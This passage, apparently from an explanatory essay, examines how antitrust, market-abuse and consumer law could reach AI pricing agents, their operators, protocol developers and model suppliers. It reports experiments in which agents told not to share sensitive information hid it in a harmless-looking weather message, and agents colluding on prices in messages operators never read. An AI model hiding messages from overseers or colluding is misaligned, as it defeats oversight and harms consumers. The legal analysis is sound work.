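Harrington's definition of collusion requires rewards and punishments. In 2018 he proposed that the law ban pricing algorithms that use such schemes, even if their owners never communicated. Authorities would test how a program responds to price cuts. Hartline and colleagues' regret audit could support a different rule, requiring a seller to show that it competes. Both rules would catch conduct that current law allows, but authorities would need access to the program or a long record of its prices.

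A columnist in Mint argues that existing legal doctrine can already reach AI agents, and warns that it "may reach too far". The CMA says that research on algorithmic collusion has produced no overall consensus.

### Messages that no operator reads

Agents may also agree on prices in messages that their operators never see. The CMA describes experiments in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

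A US prosecutor would have to persuade a court that an exchange between two programs was an agreement between their operators. Contract law offers some support, since under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. US companies can also be liable for employees who break antitrust law against instructions. But a program is not an employee, and the Supreme Court held in 1978 that criminal antitrust cases require proof of intent. An operator that did not know about the exchange would therefore be at greater risk from a civil lawsuit than a criminal charge.

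EU law may make it easier to hold the operator responsible. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare an algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's control. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the EU's highest court ruled that a firm is responsible for an outside contractor's collusion if it controlled the contractor, if it knew about the scheme and meant to contribute to it, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. The court has not yet applied this test to software.

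*Eturas* gives operators a partial defence. The court said that sending a message doesn't by itself prove that the recipient knew its contents, although other evidence might. An operator that had never opened its agent's messages could use this argument, but the Commission would reply that the agent had read them on its behalf.

Lawyers disagree about whose understanding matters when AI agents collude. According to Mondaq, the UK ban on collusion requires a meeting of human minds. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers at Linklaters, expect regulators to ask whether a business could have predicted or prevented the outcome.

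### Investigations in 2026

In March 2026, the CMA announced an investigation of Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. It suspects the hotels of sharing sensitive information through CoStar's tool. The CMA offers leniency to firms that report such exchanges, and up to £250,000 to people who report a cartel.

The Commission acknowledged in July 2025 that it had several cartel investigations involving algorithmic pricing. McCallum later said that a large screening exercise had found "red flags", but did not name any firms.

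In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, senior DOJ official Daniel Glad discussed when using pricing algorithms becomes criminal. "Software cannot launder collusion," he said, as quoted in the Daily Journal's *DOJ antitrust official warns AI pricing systems could trigger criminal collusion cases* (2026). In February, the DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission had asked whether algorithmic pricing needs new guidance, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The cases these authorities have described in detail concern shared data and pricing tools, not agents that learned by themselves to keep prices high.

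### Wash trades, false orders and fake reviews

Market-abuse law doesn't require an agreement, so it can reach one operator acting alone. US law on futures and other commodity derivatives bans spoofing, but prosecutors must prove that the trader intended to cancel the orders when placing them. In 2015, Michael Coscia, a trader who used a program to place and cancel large orders, became the first person convicted under this law. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as decoys. If an agent had learned to spoof without such a request, prosecutors would struggle to prove anyone's intent.

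The EU's Market Abuse Regulation avoids much of this difficulty, because regulators can penalise orders that give misleading signals without having to prove intent. MiCA, a separate EU regulation, applies similar rules to digital tokens admitted to trading on a regulated platform, wherever the suspicious trade takes place.

Wash trades in tokens have led to US convictions. The trading firm CLS Global pleaded guilty in 2025 after its software made wash trades in a token that the FBI created for an undercover operation.

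But a translation is neither a token nor a futures contract, so an operator that buys its own translations to improve its ratings would more likely break the laws on fraud or consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews in 2024. In the UK, HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that consumer law applies to an AI agent's conduct as it does to a person's. The CMA set out this position on 9 March in a research report and guidance for businesses. These rules mainly protect consumers, so they may not help a company whose agent was deceived.

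### Whom a court can reach

Enforcing any of these laws requires a defendant. When Willow Bridge settled, it agreed to annual audits, staff interviews and inspections of its software code. A court could order a translation agent's operator to accept similar terms and preserve its logs, but only if someone could identify the operator and the court had jurisdiction over it. The EU requires the company that runs an online marketplace to collect the names and contact details of businesses that sell to consumers there, so if no company runs the marketplace, nobody has to collect them.

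A court can sometimes treat a group as the defendant. The US commodities regulator sued Ooki DAO, whose members controlled a trading protocol by voting with tokens. The regulator delivered the court papers through a help chat on the group's website and a post in its online forum. The court accepted this and, in 2023, ordered the group to pay $643,542 after nobody appeared for the defence. A marketplace whose traders vote on fees and penalties might be treated similarly. ERC-8004's registries have no comparable group that shares control of the trading.

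**Protocol developers** are easier to find, but they usually aren't liable just for publishing software that others misuse. In 2023, a New York judge dismissed a securities lawsuit against the developers of Uniswap, a decentralised exchange where other people had sold fraudulent tokens. She compared the claim to suing a maker of self-driving cars because someone used one to rob a bank. Developers who can still change the software, or who take a share of each sale, would be more likely to be held liable if they knew about a cartel and kept helping it.

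Validators, whose computers add transactions to a blockchain, process payments without knowing what they are for. Under *AC-Treuhand*, a helper is liable only if it intended to contribute to the cartel and either knew about it or could have foreseen it. Validators would rarely meet this test. A payment facilitator is a more practical target for a court order because it could both refuse a suspect's payments and hand over its records.

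**Model suppliers** are the easiest to identify. The French Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global AI agent market in May 2026. It describes agents becoming platforms through which people reach other companies' services. MLex's *Emergence of AI agents needs close scrutiny, French antitrust enforcers say* (2026) reports that the authority wants European enforcers to watch large technology companies' investments and partnerships, whether users can switch agents, and how agents choose their answers. These concerns are about control over access to customers, and they don't make a supplier responsible for a cartel among its customers' agents.

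A supplier would face more legal risk if it acted like a pricing consultant. The CMA says consultants can be liable if they base recommendations to rivals on confidential information from each of them. A model company that trained a pricing product on its customers' private sales records could fit this description, but one that sold the same general-purpose model to two translators probably would not.

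### Strict liability for operators

Since the operator is often the only possible defendant, the law could make it liable for its agent's conduct without proof of intent or carelessness. The operator chooses the model, writes the instructions and keeps the profit. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, small changes to the instructions had large effects on prices, so operators have some control over the result. Operators would also have a reason not to read their agents' messages if liability depended on knowledge. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, moves in this direction by preventing people who develop, modify or use AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

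Strict liability could also deter collusion that is hard to detect. At a price of 8 cents, each translator overcharges its customers by 2 cents on 6,000 translations a day, or $120 a day. Private plaintiffs in US antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, or $360 for each day of collusion. Colluding raises the translator's profit by only $40 a day, so damages would deter it if the chance of having to pay them was more than 11%.

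But the same $360 is the translator's entire daily profit. If the law applied to any price above 6 cents, an operator whose agent had misjudged demand would lose everything it earned, even though a person who set the same price by hand would have done nothing illegal. An operator also can't control how a rival's agent responds. Anonymous operators could abandon their accounts, leaving the identifiable ones, who are mostly honest, to pay. Fear of lawsuits might then push small operators towards a few large suppliers that offered to cover their legal costs, making the market more concentrated.

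Much of this conflict disappears if the law treats an agent's acts as its operator's but still requires an illegal act. An operator would then be responsible if its agent sent a price-fixing message, posted a fake review or placed a misleading order, even if the operator had never asked for it. It would not be liable for a high price alone. Liability for high prices alone would require a standard that honest sellers could meet and a court could check. Existing audits can't provide one for most agents, because those agents trade too little.
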